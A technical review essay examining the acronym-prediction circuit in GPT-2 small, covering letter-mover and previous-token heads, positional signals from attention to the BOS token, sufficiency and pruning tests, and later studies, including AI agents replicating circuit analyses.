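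Head 10.10 is only a backup for IOI, but it matters in the intact model for acronyms. Whether it acts as a backup therefore depends on which other heads already perform the task on a given kind of prompt.

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found much more reuse in GPT-2 medium, the next larger model. They compared IOI with a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and has to give the colour of one of them. Of the 32 most important heads across the two circuits, 25 (78%) belong to both. Many of the shared heads carry out the last step, copying the chosen word to the output. By contrast, Merullo and colleagues note that the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small have essentially no heads in common. In IOI and the colour task, the model only has to select the answer from the prompt and copy it,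 which it can't do in the greater-than task because the end year isn't in the prompt. Acronym prompts like those García-Carrasco and colleagues used are closer to IOI and the colour task.

The idea of general copying heads fits 9.9 and 10.10 better than 8.11 and 11.4, which aren't in the IOI circuit. Those two may still be able to copy names, because a circuit includes only heads that have a measurable effect on one task, and many others may have the same ability. When Elhelo and Geva searched the weights of GPT-2 small for heads that copy names, they found all of the known name movers and 25 similar heads. Their threshold was fairly low, since a head qualified if its highest-scoring output was the right name for 15% of the names tested. Running Wang and colleagues' copying test on 8.11, the main letter mover, with both names and letters would show whether it is a general copier or a specialist.

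These heads may also do things other than copy letters. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines every head in GPT-2 small and estimates that at least 90% of them have several unrelated roles.

Gould and colleagues studied one head, 12.0, in a larger model called Pythia-1.4B. They took 128 random passages from the model's training data and looked for places where the head was especially important for predicting the next token. Most often it was continuing an ordered sequence, such as going from 14 to 15, but it also helped to predict acronyms. After "You are using Microsoft Test Manager (", for example, it helped the model to predict "MT", a single token that contains two of the initials. In cases like this, the head helps to produce letters that the tokenizer hasn't separated from their words.

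## How the heads find the right word

A letter mover head copies the letter it attends to. In "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", it could attend to " C", " K" or " L", so the model has to direct its attention to " L" to predict "L". García-Carrasco and colleagues found that the model does this using the acronym letters already in the prompt, the earlier words, and the position of each word in the text.

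This information can act in two places. The score that a head gives to " L" depends on the query, which comes from the vector at the current position, "K", and on the key, which comes from the vector at " L". Earlier parts of the model can change the query so that it fits a different word, or change the key so that it fits a different query.

### The letters already written

To test the role of the acronym's earlier letters, the researchers replaced them with random ones, so that "(CK" became "(BJ", and left the words unchanged. They then patched the residual stream at A(i−1), the position of the previous letter, from the altered run into the original one. The logit difference fell considerably, whichever layer they patched. This experiment covers only the second and third letters of the acronym, because the first has no letters before it.

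We should expect patching to have an effect at every layer, because the altered letter enters the model at A(i−1), the same position where the model makes its prediction. Patching before the first layer amounts to changing "K" to "J" in the prompt, while patching near the end copies over most of the altered run's prediction. The experiment therefore shows that the letters matter, but it doesn't show in which layers they matter.

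It also shows that the model does more than count letters. "(BJ" has as many letters as "(CK", so a head that only counted letters would still attend to the third word.

At least two rules would fit this result. The model could find the word that starts with the last letter written and move on to the next word. Or it could rule out the words whose letters it has already written, which leaves "Lender". A prompt ending in "(KC" would distinguish these rules, because the first would lead to "Knee", the word after "Cane", and the second would still lead to "Lender". García-Carrasco and colleagues don't report such a test.

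Some of the damage may also occur because "BJ" is a poor start to an acronym of "Cane Knee Lender", so the altered run contains evidence that the bracket doesn't hold an acronym. If the model then copies less from the words, the logit difference falls even if the model doesn't use the letters to choose which word to copy from.

### The earlier words

In another experiment, the researchers changed the words before the current one but kept the letters, so the prompt became "The Ego Icy Lender (CK". Patching C(i−1), the capital of the previous word, lowered the logit difference, but much less than changing the current word had.

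In layers 1 and 2, the information that mattered moved from C(i−1) to Ci (in this example, from " K" to " L"). From layer 5 on, it moved from Ci to A(i−1), where the model makes its prediction. So by the middle layers, the vector at " L" contained some information about the previous word as well as its own letter.

Patching individual heads at Ci produced many small effects and larger ones for heads 4.11, 1.0 and 2.2. On average, these three attend to the previous token, so they are previous-token heads, or fuzzy versions of them. At A(i−1), the most important heads were 5.8, 8.11 and 10.10, which attend mostly to T(i−1) and Ci. Heads 8.11 and 10.10 are also letter movers, so they apparently serve a second function here. Adding 5.8 and the three previous-token heads to the four letter movers gives the full circuit of eight heads.

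A strict previous-token head can't carry information from " K" to " L" in one step, because "nee" is in between. One head could copy it from " K" to "nee" and a later head from "nee" to " L", or a less strict head at " L" could attend two tokens back. García-Carrasco and colleagues don't say which happens, and either is possible with their three heads.

The head results are also less specific than the result for C(i−1). Replacing the residual stream at " K" changes only what the model has computed at the capital, but the altered prompt also changes "nee" to the end of "Icy". A previous-token head at " L" reads mainly that token, so some of what heads 4.11, 1.0 and 2.2 pass on may be about the rest of the previous word rather than its first letter.

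García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute the weak effect to redundancy. The route through the words brings A(i−1) the capital of the previous word, K, but the letter "K" is already at that position. The model can use that letter without attention, whereas the route through the words takes two moves between positions. Patching the words leaves the letter untouched, so the model loses little. The first of the two moves is also spread over several heads, so replacing any one of them leaves the others in place.

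Altering the letters, however, does more harm than altering the words, so the two sources can't be fully interchangeable. If they were, altering the letters would also do little harm, because the words would still supply the K. Either the model relies mainly on the letters, or it uses the letters and the words for different purposes.

### A looser form of induction

The second possibility resembles a mechanism called induction. Wang and colleagues describe induction heads as heads that recognize the pattern [A][B] … [A] and help predict [B]. They depend on previous-token heads, which write information about [A] at the position of [B]. When [A] appears again, its query matches that information, so the induction head attends to [B] and copies it.

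The acronym prompt has a similar structure. " K" comes before " L", "K" appears again after the bracket, and the model has to predict "L". But there are three differences:

- The repeated letter is a different token, because " K" has a space and "K" doesn't.
- The token right after " K" is "nee", so the head has to attend two tokens after the match instead of one.
- The model has to write "L", not the " L" it finds there.

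If the letter movers work this way, the words provide more than a backup copy of the letter. The query at "K" matches a capital that follows a K, so the key at " L" must encode that " L" follows one. A match requires both the query and the key, so damaging either should do similar harm. Damaging the words does less harm, so this kind of match can't be the only thing that directs the heads.

The experiments don't settle how much head 4.11's information about the previous word helps head 8.11 find the right word. García-Carrasco and colleagues replaced the whole output of each head, so a change in 8.11's output could mean that it attended to a different word or that it took different information from the same word. Wang and colleagues used a more selective method, path patching, which replaces a head's output only where it enters a chosen input of another head, such as the keys. Using path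 patching on 4.11 and 8.11 could show whether the information about the previous word affects where 8.11 attends.

Three of the four supporting heads also appear in the IOI circuit, in similar roles. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", heads 2.2 and 4.11 write information about the first "John" at "went". The induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 then attend from the second "John" to "went", which helps the model detect that the name is a repeat. Removing 4.11 from the isolated IOI circuit lowers its logit difference from about 3.1 to 1.75, removing 2.2 lowers it to 2.28, and removing both lowers it to 1.31. On repeated sequences of random tokens, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the previous token more than any other heads in GPT-2 small. They seem to serve a general function that the model also uses for acronyms, which may be why their effect is spread over a group of similar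 heads.

Head 5.8 is harder to characterize. From the second "John", it attends most to the start of the text and next to "went", which gets less than 0.1 of its attention. Wang and colleagues called it a fuzzy induction head. When they removed it from a version of the circuit that already lacked two other heads, the logit difference fell only from 4.07 to 3.83. Head 1.0 isn't in the IOI circuit.

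Induction could also explain why head 5.8 and the letter movers 9.9 and 10.10 attend to T(i−1). An ordinary induction head at "K" would attend to the token after " K", which is "nee", and this is T(i−1). The three heads may be collecting information about the previous capital, as García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest, or they may just be doing ordinary induction, which attends to the token just before the one with the acronym's next letter.

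### Finding the first word

At the opening bracket, the model has no earlier acronym letter to use, and the only word before "Cane" is "The". It still has to pick " C" over " K" and " L". García-Carrasco and colleagues expected it to use position here.

Wang and colleagues had already found that position helps to direct 9.9 in the IOI task. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, which they call S-inhibition heads, make the name movers attend less to the repeated name. What these heads write contains both the identity of that name and its position. By altering the two separately, Wang and colleagues found that the logit difference was roughly

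2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity

where each variable is 1 for the original information and −1 for its opposite, and identity is 0 for a random name. Position therefore counts more than twice as much. It seems to be relative position, since adding text at the beginning while keeping the distance between the two mentions the same left the logit difference almost unchanged, at 3.57 instead of 3.56. None of these four heads is in the acronym circuit, so 9.9 must get its directions some other way when it copies letters.

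GPT-2's most obvious source of information about position is the positional embedding, a vector it adds to each token's embedding before the first layer. García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped the positional embeddings of C1 and C3, so that " C" received the vector for position 6 and " L" the vector for position 2. Head 8.11's attention barely changed, though it should have shifted to " L" if the head used these vectors to find the first word. The results were similar for every pair of capitals and all four letter movers.

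This rules out the positional embeddings of the capitals as the main source. The embeddings of the other tokens, such as "ane" and "ender", were unchanged, so some information about position could still reach the capitals from those tokens.

### The docstring circuit

García-Carrasco and colleagues took their next idea from a circuit that Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak described in 2023. Heimersheim and Janiak studied a small model with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs, which could complete the documentation (docstring) of a Python function. The function's first line lists its arguments, for example "load", "size", "files" and "last". The docstring then describes them in order, with "param" before each name. After the entries for "load" and "size", the model should write "files".

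Head 1.4 in this model attends from the newest "param" to the argument in the most recent entry. Induction alone doesn't explain this, because both "load" and "size" follow an earlier "param", so something has to mark "size" as the later one. Swapping the positional embeddings of the two names made little difference.

The information came from head 0.4, in the first layer. This head gives nearly the same score to every token, so its attention to the BOS token falls steadily through the text. When Heimersheim and Janiak swapped head 0.4's attention patterns at the two names, head 1.4 reversed its preference and attended more to the earlier entry.

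### How attention to the BOS token encodes position

Causal masking prevents each token in GPT-2 from attending to later tokens, so a token further into the text divides its attention among more positions.

Suppose a head gives every visible token the same score. C1 is at position 2, so it sees three tokens (the BOS token, "The" and itself) and gives each of them 1/3 of its attention. C2 sees five tokens and gives each 1/5, and C3 sees seven and gives each 1/7. In general, with positions counted from zero,

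A(p, 0) = 1 / (p + 1)

where A(p, 0) is the attention that position p pays to the BOS token. The weight depends only on how far the token is from the start. If the head also writes a distinctive vector v when it attends to the BOS token, and nothing in that direction when it attends to other tokens, it adds v/3 at C1, v/5 at C2 and v/7 at C3. A later head can then use the amount of v in each key to tell the three capitals apart.

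This calculation is an illustration. Equal scores are guaranteed only in a special case that *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) describes, where a causal model without positional encodings receives the same token at every position. Every head then spreads its attention evenly, whatever its query and key weights. GPT-2 has positional embeddings and the acronym prompts contain different tokens, so the real attention weights will differ.

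The BOS token is also a good reference point because the first position can attend only to itself, so nothing later in the text can affect it. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) confirmed this in two larger models. With the same BOS token in front of eight different prompts, the vector at that position had exactly the same length in every prompt, at each layer measured. A head that attends to BOS therefore always reads the same vector, and only the attention weight varies.

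### Swapping attention to the BOS token

García-Carrasco and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small by swapping the attention values from C1 and C3 to the BOS token. For example, if a head's attention to BOS was 0.33 from C1 and 0.14 from C3, they changed these values to 0.14 and 0.33. They did this for each head in the model separately. The swap lowered the logit difference for some heads and raised it for others.

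They then swapped together all the heads whose individual swaps had lowered the logit difference by at least 1%, and looked at the attention of head 8.11. The biggest change came at the first letter. Swapping both the BOS attention and the positional embeddings of C1 and C3 moved the head's attention, on average, from the first letter to the third. Most of this change came from the BOS attention, which seems to be the more important source of positional information.

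The second and third letters changed less, as we would expect if the model can rely on the letters already written.

Only the swap between C1 and C3 had a considerable effect. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that C2 is too close to the other two capitals for a swap with it to disturb the model much. The equal-score calculation gives the same order:

| Swapped capitals | BOS attention with equal scores | Difference | Reported effect on the letter movers' attention |
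| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C1 and C3 | 1/3 and 1/7 | 0.190 | Considerable, mostly at the first letter |
| C1 and C2 | 1/3 and 1/5 | 0.133 | Almost negligible |
| C2 and C3 | 1/5 and 1/7 | 0.057 | Almost negligible |

The sizes fit less well, because swapping C1 and C2 did almost nothing even though the difference between them is 70% of the difference between C1 and C3. If head 8.11 just picked the capital with the most BOS attention, that swap should have moved its attention to the second word. So other information probably also favours C1, and the BOS signal has to change a lot to outweigh it. If the researchers chose the heads separately for each pair, which they don't make clear, the weaker swaps may also have involved fewer heads.

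### Limits of the swapping experiment

The researchers chose heads whose swap had already hurt the prediction, so the large effect of swapping them all together isn't surprising. The result shows that these heads can change where 8.11 attends, but not what share of the position information they normally provide. The researchers also didn't compare the effect with that of swapping an equal number of randomly chosen heads.

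Ruscio and colleagues made such a comparison when they measured how far attention scores in Llama-3.2-1B, a later model, depend on absolute position. Zeroing the 52 heads that attend most to the first position reduced this dependence by 8%, but zeroing 52 random heads reduced it by 17%. Without the random heads, the 8% might have looked like evidence that the chosen heads contribute more to this dependence than others do.

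García-Carrasco and colleagues propose that the heads whose swap raised the logit difference work in the opposite direction to keep the model from becoming overconfident. They compare these heads to the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, two heads that lower the score of the name they attend to. The comparison is loose, because negative name movers act directly on the output, whereas this experiment changes what heads write at the capitals, several tokens before the prediction. The researchers leave the question of what these heads do to later work. A full account of how GPT-2 encodes position would have to include them, but choosing only the swaps that lowered the logit difference leaves them out.

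The swap also creates attention patterns that the model never produces. If it exchanges just the two BOS weights, as the paper's description suggests, the weights at each capital no longer add up to 1. If every token had the same attention score, they would add up to 0.81 at C1 and 1.19 at C3. Some of the effect could come from this mismatch rather than from the false position.

Finally, attention to the BOS token can reflect more than the number of tokens. For example, a head might attend to earlier capitalized words, and to the BOS token when there are none. At C1 it would find only "The", so most of its attention might go to the BOS token, while at C3 it would find two earlier words of the phrase. Its BOS attention would then mark C1 as the first word of the phrase, not as the third token of the text. The swap would affect this head in the same way as a head that tracks the number of tokens.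 García-Carrasco and colleagues don't report the BOS attention at C1, C2 and C3, which would at least show how close it is to 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7.

### Position from the causal mask in other models

Other research supports the general claim that causal masking can supply position. The clearest evidence comes from models without any positional encoding. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained such models and compared them with models that had learned positional embeddings, the kind GPT-2 uses. At 125 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 small, the perplexity was 22.15 without positional embeddings and 22.04 with them. (Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.)

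The models without position encodings still learned to represent position. A small network trained to predict a token's position from their internal vectors failed at the start of the model, but by the middle layers it did about as well as on a model with learned position embeddings. The models' predictions also depended on position. When Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before a target, the average loss on that target rose from about 4 to about 11.

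They conjectured that causal masking lets the model estimate how many tokens come before the current one. To test this, they trained a model in which every token can attend to all the others, so the number of visible tokens is the same at every position. Without positional encodings, its perplexity was 147.18, compared with 4.06 with learned positional embeddings.

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that, with suitable weights, the first layer alone can recover each token's absolute position in a model with a BOS token and no positional encodings. The method is essentially the one in the illustration, where the layer attends evenly to all visible tokens and reads off the BOS token's contribution. But the proof shows only that such weights exist. In the trained models that the study examined, attention patterns most resembled those of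 models that encode the distance between tokens rather than absolute position.

Causal masking could create other signals besides attention to the BOS token. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, point out that neighbouring positions attend to almost the same set of tokens, so their vectors should be similar. For a given position, they took pairs of earlier positions and checked how often the one nearer to it had the more similar vector. This was close to 50% before the first layer, as expected by chance, and usually above 80% after it, even in untrained models.

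Zuo and colleagues also tested an older proposal that vectors get shorter at later positions because they average over more tokens. This held fairly well in untrained models but much less well in trained ones, and in one example the order was reversed in the last layer. A signal that causal masking creates automatically may therefore be unusable after training, which is a reason to measure the BOS signal in GPT-2 directly rather than infer it from the mask.

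These studies show that the proposed mechanism is plausible, but none examines GPT-2 small on acronyms. GPT-2 also has positional embeddings, so it doesn't need the causal mask to supply position. *The Impact of Positional Encoding* and the study by Zuo and colleagues cover models without explicit positional encodings. Ruscio and colleagues studied models with rotary encodings, which build the distance between two tokens into their attention score. They didn't trace the position signal to any particular behaviour.

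### Acronyms further into a text

The signal in the illustration weakens quickly as more tokens come before the three words. With 20 more tokens between the BOS token and the words, C1 would give the BOS token 1/23 of its attention and C3 would give it 1/27. The difference would be about 0.006, a thirtieth of the difference in the acronym prompts. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) notes that this kind of signal is weaker than what a model can get from explicit positional embeddings.

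Other models show a similar decline. Ruscio and colleagues found that dependence on absolute position was strongest in the first five tokens, about a quarter as strong over the next seven, half that up to the 25th, and small after that. Causal masking accounted for 49% to 80% of the dependence in the first five tokens, depending on the model. Haviv and colleagues could still estimate positions much further into a text, but less precisely than at the start.

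In all 800 acronym prompts, the three words come near the start, where the signal should be strongest. Real acronyms usually come much later in a document. GPT-2 probably has to use other cues to write the first letter there, such as the start of the capitalized phrase or its distance from the bracket. Running the same prompts with unrelated text in front would show whether head 8.11 still finds the first word, and whether swapping the BOS attention still misdirects it.

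## How much of the behaviour the eight heads explain

Activation patching identified eight of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. To check whether these eight are enough to predict acronyms, García-Carrasco and colleagues replaced the output of every head with its average over the 800 prompts, then restored the eight heads one after another.

With every head averaged, the logit difference was negative, as we should expect when the model has no information about which words are in the prompt. It then gives each letter much the same score whatever the prompt, so the right letter scores highest only when it happens to be the one that usually does. Restoring head 8.11 alone raised the logit difference for the third letter from about −1 to about 2, which changes the odds of the right letter against the strongest wrong one from about 0.4:1 to about 7:1. Restoring all eight heads returned the logit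 difference to its normal level, or slightly above it.

García-Carrasco and colleagues write that they ablated every component outside the circuit, which would include the MLPs. But they describe the starting point as "ablating every head" and mention only heads in their conclusion, so they probably left the MLPs intact. If so, the version that matched the full model had eight working heads and twelve working MLPs, with the other 136 heads replaced by averages.

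### What the averages leave in place

The averages could account for much of the behaviour, because the capitals and the bracket are at the same positions in all 800 prompts. If the researchers averaged each position separately, as is usual (the paper doesn't specify), then a head that marks position 2 as the start of the first word has nearly the same output there in every prompt, so replacing that output with its average changes almost nothing.

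Some heads help 8.11 find the first word by attending to the BOS token. Most of them are presumably outside the circuit, since García-Carrasco and colleagues mention in their later paper on extracting circuits that heads outside it supply some of its positional information. The sufficiency test leaves this information in place, so it can't show that the eight heads find the right word by themselves.

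The result for 8.11 alone suggests that position matters even for the third letter. When 8.11 is the only head still running on "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", the vector at " L" contains nothing specific to "Cane" or "Knee", because only other attention heads could have brought it there. The vector at "K" contains that letter but nothing about the "C" before it. So 8.11 can't identify " L" as the capital that follows a K. It might attend less to " K" because it matches the letter just written, but that wouldn't distinguish " L" from " C". To attend more to " L", it must use some information about position, which it can get from the averages or from the positional embeddings. The averages would help much less on prompts where the words could start anywhere.

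### Are the eight heads necessary?

This test only shows that the eight heads can do the task when the outputs of the other 136 are replaced with their averages. García-Carrasco and colleagues conclude from it that acronym prediction relies on the circuit, but it doesn't show whether the model needs the eight heads. The paper doesn't report the reverse test, in which the eight heads are averaged and the other 136 are left running.

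The patching experiments provide some evidence that individual heads are necessary, but they also insert a wrong letter. Replacing the output of each of the eight heads with its average would only remove their information, and other heads might make up for some of the loss, as the backup name movers do in the IOI task.

The order in which the researchers restored the heads also affects how important each one appears. They restored head 8.11 first, and it produced most of the improvement on the third letter. If head 10.10 can copy the same letter, restoring it first might also have produced a large improvement, and 8.11 would then have appeared less important.

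### Two heads are nearly enough

In December 2024, García-Carrasco and colleagues published a method that removes parts of a model automatically, and tried it on the third letter of the acronym. The method starts at the last layer and works backwards. At each head, it does the following:

1. Replace the head's output with its average over a set of acronym prompts.
2. Measure how much further this moves the model's predictions from those of the full model, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
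3. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, remove the head for good and keep only its average output. Otherwise, put the head back.

The researchers ran this five times on different batches of prompts, then five more times when the MLPs could also be removed. The full model predicts about 90.6% of third letters correctly.

| | Only heads removable | Heads and MLPs removable |
| --- | --- | --- |
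| Accuracy on the third letter | 99.92% | 78.64% |
| Reduction in parameters, excluding embeddings | 32.88% | 63.70% |
| Share of the eight published heads kept | 20%, or 1.6 heads | 40%, or 3.2 heads |
| Heads kept from outside the eight | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| MLPs kept | 12 | About 6 |

The head counts in the table follow from the percentage recovery rates in the paper, and the number of MLPs in the last column follows from the reduction in parameters.

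So two heads and all the MLPs predict the third letter almost perfectly. This fits the earlier result for 8.11, but makes it hard to regard the other six heads as essential for predicting it. García-Carrasco and colleagues explain the low recovery rates partly by the fact that some of the eight heads contribute very little. Others may matter when patched with outputs from another prompt, but can be replaced with an average. They add that the choice of metric and the order of removal also affect the rates.

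They find it reassuring that the method kept only 0.30% of the 136 heads outside the published circuit. But this false positive rate would be low for any model that keeps just two heads, since it would be only 1.5% even if both came from outside. Chance is a better comparison, because two heads picked at random would include 0.11 of the published eight on average, while the method found 1.6.

All five runs that removed only heads ended at exactly the same size, so each kept two heads. The reported averages and standard deviations are then possible only if both heads came from the published eight in three runs, and one came from outside the eight in the other two. Using a different batch of prompts was apparently enough to make the method swap one head for another, with almost no loss of accuracy. García-Carrasco and colleagues don't name the heads that each run kept.

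The two-head model also does the task better than GPT-2 small. That helps if the goal is a small acronym predictor, but not if the goal is to explain GPT-2. The full model gets about 9% of third letters wrong and the two-head model almost none, so the two can give the same answer at most 90.7% of the time. The two-head model lacks whatever causes the full model's errors. The cause could be heads that lower the score of a copied letter, or heads that push the model towards a different kind of text. Averaging over acronym prompts would make any such push the same in every prompt, and the averages should favour an acronym overall.

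When the researchers set outputs to zero instead, they could remove only about 20% of the parameters before accuracy collapsed. If all of those parameters belonged to heads, they removed about 86 heads and kept 58. The same task therefore seems to need two heads or dozens, depending on what replaces the outputs of the others. García-Carrasco and colleagues explain that zero ablation also removes the support that other heads give to the circuit, such as information about position.

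### Why the MLPs seemed irrelevant

Accuracy fell well below the full model's when the method could also remove MLPs. This seems to contradict the acronym study by García-Carrasco and colleagues, who patched the MLPs and found that they weren't relevant.

Both results can be true, because the two experiments remove different information. The patching test changed only the current word, so it preserved anything an MLP computes from the other tokens alone. For example, an MLP might convert the final "K" into a form that helps a letter mover find the next word. Averaging over the dataset would destroy this conversion, because other prompts have different letters in that position.

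The number of MLPs removed also matters. Patching one MLP leaves the other eleven working, and the embedding of " L" still reaches the letter movers. Pruning removed five or six MLPs together, so several small losses could add up. The MLPs may therefore be necessary as a group even if no single one carries the letter.

The MLPs may also be necessary for almost everything the model does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined five newer models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and found that circuits for different tasks consist largely of the same MLP blocks. Removing one task's circuit damaged an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit did. If GPT-2 small is similar, its MLPs could be essential for acronyms without doing anything specific to them. It would then be reasonable to leave the MLPs out of the circuit if the aim is to find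 what sets acronym prediction apart, but not to list everything acronym prediction needs.

### Do the heads form three groups?

García-Carrasco and colleagues sorted the eight heads into three groups by role. Haklay and colleagues tested this grouping in March 2026 as part of their study of AI agents. For each of six published circuits, they gave an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 the list of heads or MLPs and 20 example prompts, and asked it to work out what each component does. The agent could look at attention patterns, patch outputs, convert a head's output into token scores, and write new prompts to test its ideas. Claude then sorted the components into groups based on the agent's descriptions.

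Haklay and colleagues' version of the published grouping puts the four letter movers in one group, heads 4.11, 1.0 and 2.2 in another, and head 5.8 in a third by itself. This is simpler than the original account, in which heads 8.11 and 10.10 have the same role as 5.8.

An agent could disagree with the published grouping and still be right, so the researchers also wanted a measure that didn't depend on the published answer. They reasoned that if two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. For each pair of heads, they swapped the QK weights and measured the change in the next-token probabilities, then did the same with the OV weights. The distance between the heads is the average of the two changes:

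distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ · (√JSD_QK + √JSD_OV)

Here JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions before and after the swap. It is zero if the swap changes nothing. The researchers measured these distances on 40 prompts per task.

They then scored each grouping by how close its members are to each other. Let a be a head's average distance to the other heads in its group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is

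(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score of the grouping is the average over all its heads. It ranges from −1 to 1, and is positive when heads are, on the whole, closer to their own group than to any other.

For acronyms, the published grouping scored 0.16 and random groupings averaged −0.18. The agent's groupings averaged −0.02, but the best scored 0.30. Haklay and colleagues also tested a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its descriptions in a single pass. Its groupings averaged 0.00, and the best also scored 0.30.

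The published grouping therefore captures some real similarity between the heads, but it isn't the best one by this measure. The systems' groupings tended to score higher the more closely they matched the published one (a rank correlation of 0.51), which gives it some further support. The best score, 0.30, is less impressive because it is the highest of fifteen attempts whose scores varied widely. Haklay and colleagues don't report which grouping achieved it, so we can't tell whether that grouping moved a single head or split up the letter movers.

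The systems grouped heads separately for each token position, so they could not group a letter mover with 4.11, which acts at the capitals. With five heads at one position and three at the other, there are only 260 possible groupings, so one could score them all. The separation by position may also give the systems an advantage over the random groupings, if those mixed heads from different positions.

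The distance measure also has a weakness, because swapping two heads changes little both when they do the same job and when neither matters much. Patching heads 4.11, 1.0 or 2.2 individually had only a small effect, so these three might seem similar only because each matters little. The score provides no evidence about head 5.8, because a group of one has no internal distances and normally gets a score of zero.

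### Could the agent have known the answer?

An agent that reproduces a published result may have learned it in training. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the IOI circuit without running any experiments, it listed specific heads and their roles. GPT-5, which judged whether the agent's descriptions matched the published ones, also recalled parts of that circuit. The researchers confirmed memorization for "at least" IOI but don't report it for acronyms.

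The acronym results may still have this problem. Claude's list of IOI heads included 9.9, 2.2, 4.11 and 5.8, half of the heads in the acronym circuit. It described 9.9 as a head that copies names, and 2.2 and 4.11 as previous-token heads. An agent that recognized the model could reuse these descriptions for acronyms with few changes. The roles are also easy to guess, since anyone who sees "The Chief Executive Officer (CE" would expect some head to copy the O.

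Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on its experiments by mixing random noise into the results for IOI, the only task they tested this way. Its performance fell clearly once noise made up more than 70% of the results, so memory alone can't explain how well it did. At lower noise levels it did almost as well as before, either because it could still detect the pattern or because it had memorized the answer.

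In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had another AI agent replicate the acronym study, and a second system then checked the agent's work by rerunning it. The two runs found overlapping circuits, but the correlation used to score the circuit was 0.66 in the agent's run, where it was calculated on only some of the examples, and 0.72 in the rerun. The higher score isn't evidence for the published eight heads, because the rerun was compared only with the agent's own work.

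### Other sets of eight heads

There are about 3.8 trillion ways to choose eight heads from 144, and other choices may also work. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the published set with altered sets of the same size in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They randomly removed some of the eight heads and added the same number from outside the set, making 30 random sets for each number of swaps. The percentages they report are consistent with a total of 120 altered sets.

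Geng and colleagues tested whether the usual scores identify the better of two circuits. They defined the better circuit as the one that more often gave the same answer as the full model, right or wrong, on 100 new prompts when outputs from other prompts replaced everything outside the circuit. They then scored the same circuits on different prompts by how closely their output probabilities matched the full model's, using three kinds of replacement. The table shows how often the score for the acronym task ranked the worse circuit higher and, in brackets, the average gap in agreement between the two circuits in those cases, in percentage points.

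| Replacement outside the circuit | Published set against an altered set | Two altered sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs from other prompts | 5.8% (1.48) | 7.8% (4.01) |
| Averages | 15.8% (7.06) | 20.2% (15.70) |
| Zeros | 5.8% (18.44) | 33.8% (25.48) |

When averages were used, as in the sufficiency test, the score ranked the worse set higher in about one in six comparisons that involved the published heads. Geng and colleagues attribute such errors to "context distortion", in which the heads in the circuit still compute normally but receive inputs that the full model would never give them. A set of heads can then score well because it happens to suit the averages. In support of this explanation, they found that restoring some of the full model's signals reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors taken from across their tasks.

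A high score under mean ablation is not enough to single out these eight heads, but that doesn't make them a poor choice. The score was right in most comparisons, and when it was wrong, it ranked the published set too high in some cases and too low in others. The standard for "better" also depends on replacing outputs, so part of the 15.8% comes from differences between two ways of ablating a model.

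### Several circuits for one task

The altered sets in that test mostly keep some of the published heads. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits with as little in common as possible, on tasks other than acronyms. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that performs the IOI task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing any connection from the first. Both circuits chose the right name every time, with all other connections set to zero. One has 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, and they share 96, or 4.1% of the connections that appear in either. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. For the other tasks they tested, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%.

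Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has many valid circuits and that researchers shouldn't call any one of them *the* mechanism. Another explanation is that the search finds routes that could do the task but that the full model doesn't rely on. Their smallest circuit, for example, has only three connections: from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from 10.7 to the output. It still picks the right name 86.7% of the time.

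Head 10.7 normally lowers the score of the word it attends to. In this circuit its query and key receive no input, so it should attend equally to every position. In the sentence about Mary and John, John appears twice and Mary once, so the head would lower the score of "John" more. This probably explains how such a small circuit can predict "Mary". If so, the circuit is in effect counting names, which is very different from the method that Wang and colleagues described. In the full model, 10.7 lowers the score of the right answer. A circuit can be sufficient for a task without showing how the model normally does it.

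Nobody seems to have run this kind of search for acronyms. The result may also not apply to circuits made of whole heads. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections in Chen and colleagues' analysis but only 144 heads, so far fewer alternative circuits are possible. The most direct evidence for acronyms is still the pruning study, where two of the five two-head models used a head from outside the published circuit.

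### Dependence on the prompt format

A circuit may also work only on the kind of prompt researchers used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for different versions of the same task, such as IOI sentences with three people. Across 136 pairs of versions, covering four tasks and three models, a circuit found on one version often failed on the other. For some pairs of IOI versions, neither circuit worked on the other version's prompts.

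Even small changes to a prompt can change the circuit. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced circuits for individual IOI prompts and found no single circuit that covers them all. In GPT-2 small, the circuit's structure depended mainly on which of the two names came first. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues excluded their three-connection circuit from the search, they could no longer find a circuit that handled both orders of names well, but they could still find a good one for each order separately.

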